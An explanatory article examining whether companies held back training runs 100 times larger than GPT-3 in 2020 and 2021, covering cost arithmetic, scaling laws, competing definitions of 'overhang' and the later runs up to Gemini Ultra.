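# The Compute Overhang Hypothesis After GPT-3: Did Institutions Hold Back Larger Training Runs in 2020 and 2021?

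## GPT-3, training compute and the meaning of "overhang"

The compute overhang hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why language models did not grow faster in 2020 and 2021. According to the hypothesis, the largest technology companies already had the money and chips to train models about 100 times larger than GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, but held back because the people who controlled their budgets did not believe larger models would be worth the money. The claim about resources comes from Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, a post of 27 July 2020 on the forum LessWrong. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar firms, "with timelines measured in months", but the projects did not arrive that quickly. The claim about belief comes mainly from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who wrote in a comment under the post that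 OpenAI's competitors could easily find the computing budget but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

A language model predicts how a text continues. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It calculates its prediction with parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve the predictions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every token). OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered crawl of the web, using Nvidia V100 chips in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

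Earlier systems typically needed thousands of labelled examples to learn a new task, but GPT-3 could often manage with a few dozen in its input and no further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71.2% this way, ahead of the models trained specially to answer such questions from memory. It did badly on some tests, including ones that ask whether one sentence follows from another.

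### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For a dense model with N parameters and D training tokens, a short rule gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token the model processes in training. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or four more. The rule leaves out attention, the step that relates the tokens of a passage to one another, because it usually accounts for less than 10% of the total in models of this kind.

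For GPT-3 the calculation is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Brown and colleagues, who used the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion, give 3.14 × 10^23, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. A machine running at that speed would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3.

GPT-3 used about ten times as much compute as T5-11B, a large text model that Google had trained the year before using 382 petaflop/s-days. But Gwern Branwen (2020) pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that GPT-3 used only about twice the estimated compute of AlphaGo Zero, a program with which Google's subsidiary DeepMind had mastered Go. One of OpenAI's richest competitors had therefore already carried out a run roughly half the size, for a different purpose.

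Parameter counts alone can mislead. T5 uses only half its parameters on any given token, so its multiplier is 3 instead of 6. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a small part of the network, so it can have a huge parameter count but use modest training compute. "100 times larger" is therefore best read as 100 times GPT-3's training compute, or about 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP (364,000 petaflop/s-days). Jones also calculated his costs per petaflop/s-day. That much compute could train a model with 100 times the parameters on the same amount of text, or one with ten times the parameters on ten times the text. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) recounts how researchers in 2022 used the same 6ND rule to reach a new answer on how best to divide compute between parameters and text.

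### Why larger models looked predictable

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its parameters, data and compute. The error in question is the loss, a number that falls as the model assigns higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the usual form, which for compute looks like this:

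L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. In language models α is small, so even a modest reduction in loss requires a large multiple of compute.

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss fell along smooth power-law curves. In their fit, which has no floor term, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.050) when the experimenter divides the compute well between model size and data. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by about 11%, and 100 times lowers it by about 21%. Kaplan and colleagues described these as diminishing returns. The curves were valuable because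 they were regular enough for a laboratory to fit one to cheap models and estimate the loss of an expensive model before paying to train it.

OpenAI tested this four months later with GPT-3, training eight models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The loss stayed close to the curve for another two orders of magnitude of compute. Brown and colleagues credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would continue to improve. GPT-3 also beat the record on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, by 8 percentage points with no examples in its input and by 18 with them. Sceptics had concluded that ever larger hardware and datasets were not the way forward after a doubling of model size between two recent record-holders improved the LAMBADA score by only 1.5%.

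Some people who later championed scaling shared these doubts. Branwen admits he had thought that the curves were starting to bend and that growth beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. This makes a budget committee's doubts in early 2020 more understandable, but they were harder to justify after GPT-3 was published in May. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of a workshop on GPT-3, records that several participants expected the trend to continue well past GPT-3's size.

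Kaplan and colleagues also warned that two of their formulas must eventually contradict each other. Under their formula for using compute efficiently, models needed very little extra text as they grew, so the predicted loss would at some point drop below what that amount of text could support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and said that the figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3, at 3,640, was already inside that range, and a run 100 times larger, at 364,000, would have been past its upper end. In the summer of 2020, the published law was therefore a strong reason to expect further gains from the next few increases in scale, but a weaker reason to expect them from a single 100-fold jump.

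Loss also doesn't directly measure usefulness, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lowering it would improve performance on the tasks people care about. GPT-3's results were encouraging over the range OpenAI tested, though uneven across tasks.

### Two meanings of "overhang"

The word "overhang" predates GPT-3 and first referred to a different gap. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), an article in the philosophy journal *Think*, supposes that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms for human-like general intelligence prove very hard to find. When someone finally writes the software, a vast stock of cheap hardware already exists to run it, so copies of the AI could spread and soon outnumber people. LessWrong's wiki cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", for the concept. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also used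 "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* when he discussed how abruptly machines might overtake humans.

In this older sense, the missing ingredient is an idea. LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang* shows how much an idea can help, using an example from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. Between 1988 and 2003, a standard production-planning problem became about 43 million times faster to solve. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000.

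Jones applied the word "overhang" to a different situation, in which the method was already public. He defined an overhang as a period in which people have long been able to build transformative AI (AI that remakes the economy) but have not done so because nobody has realised that it is possible. But he set out to show only that a company could buy a far larger training run than anyone had yet bought, and he said he did not know whether the resulting model would be transformative.

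Compute overhang here means the gap between the largest training run that some organisation could carry out at an acceptable price and the largest that anyone has carried out. If a company could accept the price of a run of 3.15 × 10^25 FLOP when the record was 3.15 × 10^23, the overhang was a factor of 100. This 2020 sense of the term concerns training a model whose recipe is already published. An overhang of this kind can exist independently of one in the older sense, which concerns the hardware available to run an AI after somebody has invented it.

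By 2023 the term had picked up further meanings. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) complained that researchers were using several definitions and had agreed on none. He had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept was useless, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. His own candidate for a standard definition was that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs "could quickly be scaled up", but he still preferred that people avoid the term or define it each time.

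The replies supported his point. One commenter listed half a dozen ways he used the word, including for the chance that small groups far from the frontier make breakthroughs and for how quickly engineers cut the cost of a capability once it exists. Another proposed separate terms for an overhang before human-level AI and one after it. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, took the word to mean that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, with perhaps 10,000 needed to train GPT-4, the 2023 successor to GPT-3, and about eight to run it.

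Stein-Perlman's proposed definition is close to the one adopted here, but it usefully adds the word "quickly", since almost any run becomes affordable if the buyer can wait ten years for cheaper chips. The hypothesis about 2020 is interesting because Jones described a timescale of months.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

An overhang is only a measured gap, and a gap may have good causes or bad ones. To say that institutions were to blame takes two more terms. A binding constraint is a factor whose removal, with all else unchanged, would have made the larger run happen sooner. Institutional friction is delay that comes from an organisation's beliefs, budgeting, incentives or approval rules when it already has the money, the chips and the skills. The hypothesis then comes apart into four claims:

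1. Affordability: at least one organisation could have paid for a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's without straining its budget.
2. Feasibility: the chips, networks, software, text and engineers needed for the run existed, or somebody could have brought them together within months.
3. Capability: the resulting model would have been much more capable than GPT-3.
4. Friction: institutional friction was the binding constraint.

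Each can fail while the others hold. Jones was confident about affordability, based on cost estimates ranging from $5 million for GPT-3 to $1 billion or more for its successor. He was much less sure about feasibility. He wrote that connecting 500,000 V100 chips is an entirely different challenge from connecting 500, and that validating new methods for it might take longer than months. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports that a participant in the 2020 discussions of GPT-3 compared such projects to particle-accelerator experiments. The participant was making a related point, that a run like this needs infrastructure, algorithms and testing teams that can work together. An institution with enough money can hire such teams, but seldom within three months.

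A larger training run could have been affordable and feasible without producing a much more capable model. A company could have bought the chips, finished the run and got a model only somewhat better than GPT-3, because the scaling law had broken down or because the engineers had divided the compute badly between parameters and training text. In that case, any friction that held back the run would have delayed only a modest improvement.

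The friction claim depends on the other three. If nobody could have carried out the run, persuading company leaders to attempt it would not have helped, and friction was not the binding constraint. But the other three claims could all be true without friction being the cause. The usual argument is that the companies had the means and the model would have been worth having, yet they did not build it, so they cannot have believed in it. This argument works only if other explanations have been ruled out. Within days, a commenter on Jones's post suggested one. The commenter pointed out that Google had invented the transformer, the design on which GPT-3 is based, and that its people were not stupid, so perhaps engineers learn how to train a model with a trillion parameters only after they have trained one with 100 billion.

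Constraints can also overlap. Suppose that a company's directors would have refused to fund a training run and that its suppliers could not have delivered the chips anyway. Removing only one of these obstacles would not have led to a run, so on the strict definition neither binds alone, though together they stop the project. Testimony that executives were sceptical therefore does not show that their scepticism was the binding constraint unless there is also evidence that the chips were available.

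A company could have had the money, hardware and engineers for a larger run, believed in scaling, and still been right to wait. In an invented example, a search company in mid-2020 has $20 billion a year for research, a large cluster and engineers who have trained big models. The larger run would cost $500 million now. Its planners expect that over the next 18 months, chips will halve in price per operation and better training methods will halve the number of operations the same model needs, which would reduce the cost to $125 million. Having the model 18 months earlier would earn the company an extra $150 million. Waiting saves $375 million and gives up $150 million, so the company should wait even if it has no doubts about scaling.

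If the model would instead earn $600 million in those 18 months, with the other figures unchanged, the company would lose $225 million by waiting. If it still waits because the research budget has no line for a single project of that size, or because a senior scientist considers language models a gimmick, the delay is institutional friction. From outside, the two companies look identical, since both are rich and well equipped but have no larger model.

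Unlike real companies, the invented company also paid nothing for mistakes. When OpenAI was preparing GPT-3, a bug in its filtering software left parts of some test sets in the training data. Brown and colleagues discovered this too late and reported that retraining would have cost too much. With 100 times the compute, the same mistake would have spoiled a run that cost 100 times as much at the same prices. That is a reason to try a run ten times larger first.

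## The 2020 argument that a run 100 times larger was affordable

In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, compared GPT-3's cost with the annual spending of the largest technology companies. He put GPT-3's computing bill at $5 million and guessed that staff cost another $10 million, judging by the author list and the size of OpenAI. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, and about $20 billion more on capital projects. Given those budgets, Jones thought it entirely plausible that a company would spend $1 billion or more on a model 100 times larger. He noted that Waymo, the self-driving car company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology much further from the market.

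The three companies' budgets add up to $120 billion, which Jones rounded to $100 billion. The companies were rivals, so none of them could draw on the whole total. For one company, $1 billion was 5% of its research budget, or 2.5% of its research and capital spending together. That is a lot for one experiment, but a company could have afforded it if its leaders wanted the result. The $1 billion estimate is also high, since 100 times $5 million is only $500 million and a model 100 times larger doesn't need 100 times the staff.

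### The price of a petaflop/s-day

The $5 million estimate assumes V100 chips that cost $10,000 each and run at 30 teraflop/s, or 30 × 10^12 operations a second. This is the V100's speed without its tensor cores, circuits that speed up the matrix multiplications used in training. At that speed, 33 chips, costing about $333,000, provide one petaflop/s. Writing off the whole price over a year gives a cost of $913 a day, which Jones rounded to $1,000 per petaflop/s-day.

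Jones then looked for the lowest price the hardware could support. The RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card, cost about $1,000, and he credited it with 125 teraflop/s using its tensor cores. Eight of these cards make a petaflop/s for $8,000, or $22 a day, which he rounded to $25. He blamed much of the difference on Nvidia's power over the price of data-centre chips. But he didn't think anyone could train a large model at $25 per petaflop/s-day, because if they could, somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

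The higher price can be checked against *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), which reports that GPT-3 took 405 V100-years to train. Jones had estimated about 500. The chips therefore averaged about 25 teraflop/s, and 405 of them would cost about $4 million at $10,000 each. If the gaming card also averaged 25 teraflop/s in a real training run, its price would rise from $22 to about $110 per petaflop/s-day.

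The table applies these prices to runs of different sizes. The top row uses the price implied by Jones's $5 million figure, which is higher than his rounded $1,000.

| Price per petaflop/s-day | GPT-3 (3,640 petaflop/s-days) | 100 times GPT-3 | One zettaflop/s-day | 1,000 times GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,374 (from the $5 million total) | $5 million | $500 million | $1.4 billion | $5 billion |
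| $1,000 (V100, rounded) | $3.6 million | $364 million | $1 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $110 (gaming card at 25 teraflop/s) | $0.4 million | $40 million | $110 million | $400 million |
| $25 (Jones's floor) | $0.09 million | $9 million | $25 million | $91 million |

The table includes a zettaflop/s-day because of an error in the post. Jones described a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 as "1 ZFLOPS-day per model, $1bn per model". But a zettaflop/s-day is a million petaflop/s-days, or about 275 times the compute used for GPT-3. He probably rounded GPT-3's compute down to 1,000 petaflop/s-days. A run 1,000 times larger would take 3.64 zettaflop/s-days, and $1 billion would cover it only if the price fell to $275 per petaflop/s-day. The error makes little difference to the 100-fold run, which one large company could afford at every price in the table. It matters more for the 1,000-fold run,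 which at the highest price would take a quarter of one company's annual research budget.

All these prices cover only the chips. The buyer also needs host computers, networking, buildings, electricity and engineers, and a cloud company gives up the rent that customers would have paid for the chips. But chips last longer than a year, and spreading their price over three years would cut the hardware cost of the run by two-thirds.

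One commenter objected that researchers train a model many times to find good settings, so the whole project costs more than a single run. The reply was that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full-size GPT-3 only once, since scaling laws let researchers learn from cheaper models first. That would reduce the cost of experiments but not eliminate it.

Jones's yearly accounting also makes it hard to see a problem with his forecast of "months". At the rate GPT-3 achieved, a run 100 times larger would occupy 40,500 V100s for a year, and the chips would cost $405 million to buy. To finish in three months, the company would need 162,000 chips, at $1.6 billion. It could use them for other work afterwards, but it would have to obtain them all at once.

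### The other constraints on Jones's list

Jones expected there to be enough text for larger runs. He assumed that the text a model needs grows with the square root of compute, so a run 100 times larger than GPT-3's would need 10 times its 300 billion tokens, or 3 trillion. A run 1,000 times larger would need about 32 times as many as GPT-3, or roughly 10 trillion. He estimated that the world's 130 million books contain more than 10 trillion tokens, and books are a small part of what people write.

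A less demanding formula from Kaplan and colleagues has the required text growing with compute to the power 0.26, so 1,000 times the compute needs only about six times the text. They also had a steeper rule for avoiding overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely, so Jones's square root was a cautious choice. He was less careful about the work of turning books into training data. Someone has to scan and clean the books and settle whether the company may use them, and Jones simply expected this to be manageable once a company decided it was worth doing.

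Jones also thought that running costs would not deter anyone. Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 could generate 100 pages using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents. Jones guessed that hardware costs five times as much as electricity, which gave him 500 pages per dollar. He multiplied the cost by 1,000 for the larger model and got $2 a page, which is still cheap compared with a human writer.

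This estimate is too high on his own assumptions. The cost of generating a page depends mainly on the number of parameters. If training text grows with the square root of compute, so does the number of parameters, so 1,000 times the training compute means about 32 times the parameters and about 6 cents a page.

Profit was harder to predict. If many companies trained similar models, competition would drive down what each could charge, and a trained model has no legal protection comparable to a drug patent. Jones doubted that this would matter while there were so many "legacy, human-driven systems to replace". Having many systems to replace suggests a large market, but it doesn't guarantee that the company that pays for the first model will earn its money back.

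He was also unsure how good the model would be. If a model 1,000 times larger was obviously better than people at a wide range of work, he expected spending to keep climbing, perhaps eventually to $1 trillion. Otherwise, he expected growth to slow to the pace at which chips improve.

Jones conceded that three more constraints might take longer than months to overcome. One was the length of text a model can handle at once. GPT-3 reads 2,048 tokens at a time, and in the standard design the computation needed to relate tokens to one another grows with the square of the length. A passage of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, is 64 times as long and needs about 4,100 times as much of this computation. Jones saw many plausible fixes. The length limit also restricts what the model can be used for more than it restricts the size of a training run.

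Jones had similar doubts about networking hundreds of thousands of chips and about buying them. He put GPT-3's $5 million of V100s at about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, and warned that several companies building models 100 times larger could exhaust the supply. By his figures, one company would be enough, since its $500 million order would equal a full quarter's sales. Google could avoid this problem because it designed its own AI chips, called TPUs. Last, he listed the predicted breakdown of the scaling law, though he suspected that he had misunderstood something about it.

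Jones's forecast of projects within months therefore fits poorly with the rest of the post, because it required that none of these slower constraints would delay them. He also mentioned that compute was doubling every 3.5 months, mostly because of rising investment. Even at that rate, a 100-fold increase takes about 23 months.

His arithmetic does support a narrower conclusion, that at least three companies could have paid for the chips in mid-2020. It doesn't establish whether a run that size was feasible or worthwhile, or what motivated the companies' decisions.

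### Branwen's explanation

Jones wrote that executives only had to stop thinking of language processing as "cutesy blue-sky research". Gwern Branwen agreed that companies could afford the larger run but doubted that executives would change their minds. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay he has revised since 2020, Branwen argues that once researchers have a design that scales, they can get increasingly sophisticated behaviour simply by training larger versions of it. He estimated that models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of chips and budgets of $10 million to $100 million. At Jones's prices, a model with ten times GPT-3's parameters, trained on the same text, would cost about $50 million, which is within that range. Branwen suggested that a 100-fold increase would cost up to a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project.

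He concluded that people were more of a limit than hardware. Google and DeepMind had the chips, budgets and staff, but he thought they lacked a vision. In a comment under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, he gave a different reason for each of Google's two AI laboratories. He called Google Brain, the in-house research group, "entirely too practical and short-term focused". He thought it would try mixture-of-experts models such as GShard, but mostly because it could expect to use them in Google Translate.

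According to Branwen, DeepMind's leaders expected to build human-level AI by reproducing the brain one module at a time, inventing and tuning each separately, which could take another decade or two. They were willing to spend heavily once a design had worked on a hard problem, as with the game-playing program AlphaZero. But they had secure funding from Google and saw no need to risk the company on one idea.

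OpenAI had less funding and fewer staff than DeepMind, so it could not win by the same method. Branwen described its commitment to scaling as a start-up's bet on a truth that others had missed. If the bet failed, OpenAI would lose little, because it would have trailed DeepMind anyway.

Branwen also drew on a 1998 observation by the roboticist Hans Moravec that powerful supercomputers would exist long before anyone let AI researchers use them, because physics simulations had more prestige. AI researchers would have to wait until the computing power they needed became cheap. Branwen thought AlexNet, the image-recognition program usually credited with starting the deep learning boom in 2012, confirmed this. A graduate student trained it on two gaming cards that had launched at $500 each. Companies could have bought that much computing power years earlier.

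The precedent makes Branwen's explanation plausible, but his evidence about Google and DeepMind was indirect. As an outsider, he relied on published research, public statements and the scorn for scaling he saw among researchers on Twitter, and he qualified his account with "as far as I can tell".

He also pointed out that by 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, nobody had announced a dense model larger than Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters. That was too soon to tell whether other laboratories were unconvinced or still preparing. One commenter on Jones's post recalled that Google Brain had needed half a year to build T5, which was only eight times larger than GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model. A laboratory that committed to a much larger model on the day GPT-3 appeared might still have had nothing to show by October.

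Jones and Branwen agreed about the budgets but made opposite forecasts. Jones expected a rush of larger projects, while Branwen thought it unlikely that many organisations would change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race. A lack of larger models would count against Jones's forecast, as he accepted nine months later, but it would not by itself confirm Branwen's reason.

### Objections and replies in 2020

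The commenter who insisted that Google's people were not stupid also suggested that Google might already have trained such a model in secret, because a company close to human-level AI would have good reasons not to announce it. Branwen answered that no such model existed, and offered his account of the two laboratories as the explanation.

Another commenter thought Google had an ordinary commercial reason to hold back. GPT-3 was probably much more expensive than the system that suggested text in Gmail, and the extra accuracy might add little. Google could sell access to such a model through its cloud business, but someone with the authority to spend $15 million would first have to believe there was a large market, and the commenter was not convinced that there was.

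The reply was that Google could use a GPT-3-like system to summarise web pages and advertisements for its search and advertising systems, where better summaries ought to be worth billions. Somebody then pointed out that Google Search already used BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model. This weakens the reply, because a larger model's value to Google depended on how much it would add to BERT, and nobody in the exchange had a figure for that.

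In a broader version of the objection, the commenter accepted that larger models would be more capable but asked whether they would repay their cost. The commenter argued that enormous compute would have improved the algorithms of 1997 without necessarily making them useful. If training a self-driving car took $20 billion of compute, the company might not earn that back before its competitors caught up. The commenter asked whether there was at least a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back for the next five years.

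The reply accepted the 30% figure but argued that a company would be foolish not to spend $1 billion on a 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology. If the first company keeps the winnings, the bet is easy to justify, since even a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1 trillion is worth $1 billion on average. But if it earns only $1.25 billion before rivals catch up, a 70% chance of that is worth $875 million, less than the stake. The dispute depended on how long a lead would last, which was the commoditisation problem that Jones had already played down. A reader on the news site Slashdot, which reprinted the opening of *Are we in an AI overhang?* the next day, was amused by how readily Jones called other people's money insignificant.

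Jones expected competition to push companies towards larger runs. Any executive could ask why a rival had a capability that their own company lacked, and OpenAI had made that question hard to avoid by letting outside developers use GPT-3. A commenter replied that asking the question was not enough, because "it takes a lot to turn the ship", and gave the example of carmakers, which could have decided at any time in the previous 15 years that electric cars were the future but had been slow to switch. Another participant added that nobody had seriously doubted where the car industry was heading, but the change always seemed so far away that a small research programme was enough.

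The comparison shows how an organisation can accept a forecast and still put off acting on it. It is less useful for deciding whether the delay was a mistake, because carmakers also had reason to wait for cheaper batteries.

That summer, a critic of Branwen argued that companies did not need to believe in the scaling hypothesis to keep building larger models, because they could see that larger models worked better and would improve their products. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software. The critic expected such companies to trail OpenAI by a few years at most. Branwen replied that a few years was enough to decide who got there first. He also doubted that commercial pressure was so reliable, since companies had ignored the methods behind AlexNet for years even though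 those methods would have given them an advantage.

The two disagreed less than they seemed to. Both expected most companies to increase model size more slowly than OpenAI, and the overhang hypothesis is meant to explain a delay of a few years. They differed on whether a company that grows its models one product at a time is acting sensibly or missing an opportunity.

### Better methods and the chess measurement

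The commenter who doubted the market for GPT-3 also suggested that Google was probably looking for better designs, and that it was too early to focus on enlarging existing ones. Others replied that this made little sense if enlarging existing models could lead to human-level AI. There was some support for waiting, though. One participant reported that somebody had tested XLNet, a language model more than a year old, on a task with only a few examples. With 0.4 billion parameters, it performed about as well as a GPT-3-style model with 5 billion. This was an informal result on a single task, but a method that needs a tenth of the parameters could save a lot of money on a large run.

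Nine days after Jones's post, a LessWrong contributor called hippke published *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), which used chess to try to measure how far better algorithms can reduce the hardware a task needs. The post uses "hardware overhang" in its older sense of hardware that could do more with better algorithms. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue needed 30 linked computers and 480 special-purpose chips to beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. Hippke asked how slow a machine could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software.

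Hippke ran 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program, played older programs and slowed-down copies of itself. Hippke varied the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine, measured how well it played with each amount of computation, and matched those amounts to the computers of different years. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating at about 68 million instructions a second, roughly the speed of an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. The gap between old and new software was equivalent to at most slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

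In July 2021, hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* repeated the work, this time using measurements of how fast Stockfish itself ran on old processors. In the new version, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer, whereas the chess programs of the time did not do so until about 2006. The gap was again about ten years at most, and hippke considered this more reliable than the earlier graph, where the gap had looked closer to 15 years.

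The benefit of extra compute also varied greatly. Halving Stockfish's compute lowered its rating by only 14 points when compute was plentiful, but by 335 points at the bottom of the range.

Both hippke's result and Jones's involve a factor of 100, but a company cannot schedule the invention of a better program the way it can schedule spending. The chess result somewhat supports the view that Google was right to look for better designs, though it comes from a single game with decades of specialised programming behind it. Hippke also found that a chess program built on a neural network, the same broad kind of system as GPT-3, lost more strength than Stockfish on slow machines.

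## The training runs that followed, 2020 to 2023

Jones published his forecast on 27 July 2020. The first model that probably used 100 times GPT-3's training compute was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google DeepMind announced on 6 December 2023, a little over 40 months later. Between those dates, at least ten organisations trained models at roughly GPT-3's scale, and for most of that time nobody published one even ten times larger.

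The compute figures below come from a public database of AI training runs kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, except the figure for PanGu-α, which was calculated with the 6ND rule. An asterisk marks an estimate. The other figures are within about 25% of what the rule gives for the developer's published parameter and token counts. A dash means there is no firm public figure.

| Model and developer | Training finished | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
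|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | – | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 1 |
| PanGu-α, Huawei and partners | – | April 2021 | 200 billion | about 40 billion | 5 × 10^22* | 0.15 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo, AI21 Labs | – | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.7 × 10^23* | 1.2 |
| HyperCLOVA, Naver | by May 2021 | September 2021 | 204 billion | – | 2.0 × 10^23* | 0.6 |
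| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | – | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 |
| Gopher, DeepMind | by December 2020 | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.0 |
| PaLM, Google | – | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | August 2022 | March 2023 | – | – | 2.1 × 10^25* | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google DeepMind | – | December 2023 | – | – | 5.0 × 10^25* | 159 |
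| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | – | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 121 |

Most models of 2021 closely resembled GPT-3. Jurassic-1, from an Israeli start-up, used 18% more compute than GPT-3, and Yuan 1.0, from the Chinese server maker Inspur, used about 11% more. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on so little text that it used only about a seventh of the compute. Megatron-Turing NLG had three times GPT-3's parameters, but a forum commenter described it as one more replication of GPT-3. The largest published run that year was probably Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which appeared on 23 December. Epoch estimates that it used 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.2 times GPT-3's compute.

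The calculations below leave out one entry in Epoch's database that would change this picture, because it is probably a mistake. Epoch lists FLAN 137B, a Google model from September 2021, at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the figure for GPT-3. But Google made FLAN by fine-tuning the base model behind LaMDA, its conversational system, and Epoch lists LaMDA at only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that uses little compute by comparison.

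The number of chips grew even more slowly than the compute. Epoch AI lists 10,000 chips for GPT-3, 4,096 for Gopher, 4,480 for Megatron-Turing NLG and 6,144 for PaLM. Newer chips were faster, so Google could train PaLM with eight times GPT-3's compute on fewer chips. Among the large language models for which Epoch gives a number, GPT-4 was the first to use more chips than GPT-3, with 25,000. Jones's 100-fold run would have needed about 162,000 V100s to finish in three months, so the companies of 2021 were repeating OpenAI's project with better hardware rather than attempting a smaller version of his.

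### Why the trillion-parameter models do not count

In January 2021 Google published the Switch Transformer, which had 1.6 trillion parameters, nine times as many as GPT-3. In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced Wu Dao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion. Someone looking at parameter counts could have concluded that Jones's forecast was coming true.

Both are mixture-of-experts models. In the Switch Transformer, a small routing network sends each token to one of many blocks, called experts. Epoch AI estimates the model's training compute at 8.2 × 10^22 FLOP, about a quarter of GPT-3's. If every token had passed through all 1.6 trillion parameters, that compute would have been enough to train on only about 8.5 billion tokens, less than 3% of the number used to train GPT-3.

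There is no reliable compute figure for Wu Dao 2.0, but the 6ND rule sets a ceiling. Training a dense model with 1.75 trillion parameters on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 3.15 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3. Reaching 100 times would take a dense model of that size trained on 3 trillion tokens. Wu Dao 2.0 used only some of its parameters on each token, so its run almost certainly took far less compute.

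Other models of that year confirm that parameter count is a poor guide to training compute. Alibaba's M6-T had over a trillion parameters but was trained on 480 chips with 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 2% of GPT-3's compute. Google's GLaM had 1.2 trillion parameters and used 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 15% more than GPT-3 and 65 times as much as M6-T.

Gwern Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay for GPT-3's second anniversary, was scathing about such models. He thought developers used the design to save compute and to impress people who did not understand why the parameter counts meant little. He also found the published samples from PanGu and Wu Dao underwhelming.

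### Which run was the first past 100 times GPT-3

The answer depends on estimates, because OpenAI and Google stopped publishing the sizes of their largest models. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch's entries with the reasoning behind each, gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, based on reports about its chips and training time. The 90% confidence interval is 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 26 to 140 times GPT-3. GPT-4, released in March 2023, may have used more than 100 times GPT-3's compute, though the central estimate is only about 67 times.

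Epoch estimated that Gemini Ultra took 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on the model's test scores and guesses about its hardware. Google may have used about 57,000 TPU v4 chips, each capable of 275 teraflop/s. If they averaged 40% of that speed, the cluster would have passed 100 times GPT-3's training compute after about 58 days and reached Epoch's figure after about 92. Both are plausible lengths for a training run, but the number of chips and their average speed are uncertain. Epoch's earlier estimate, from February 2024, was 9 × 10^25, and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis put the run at 7 × 10^25.

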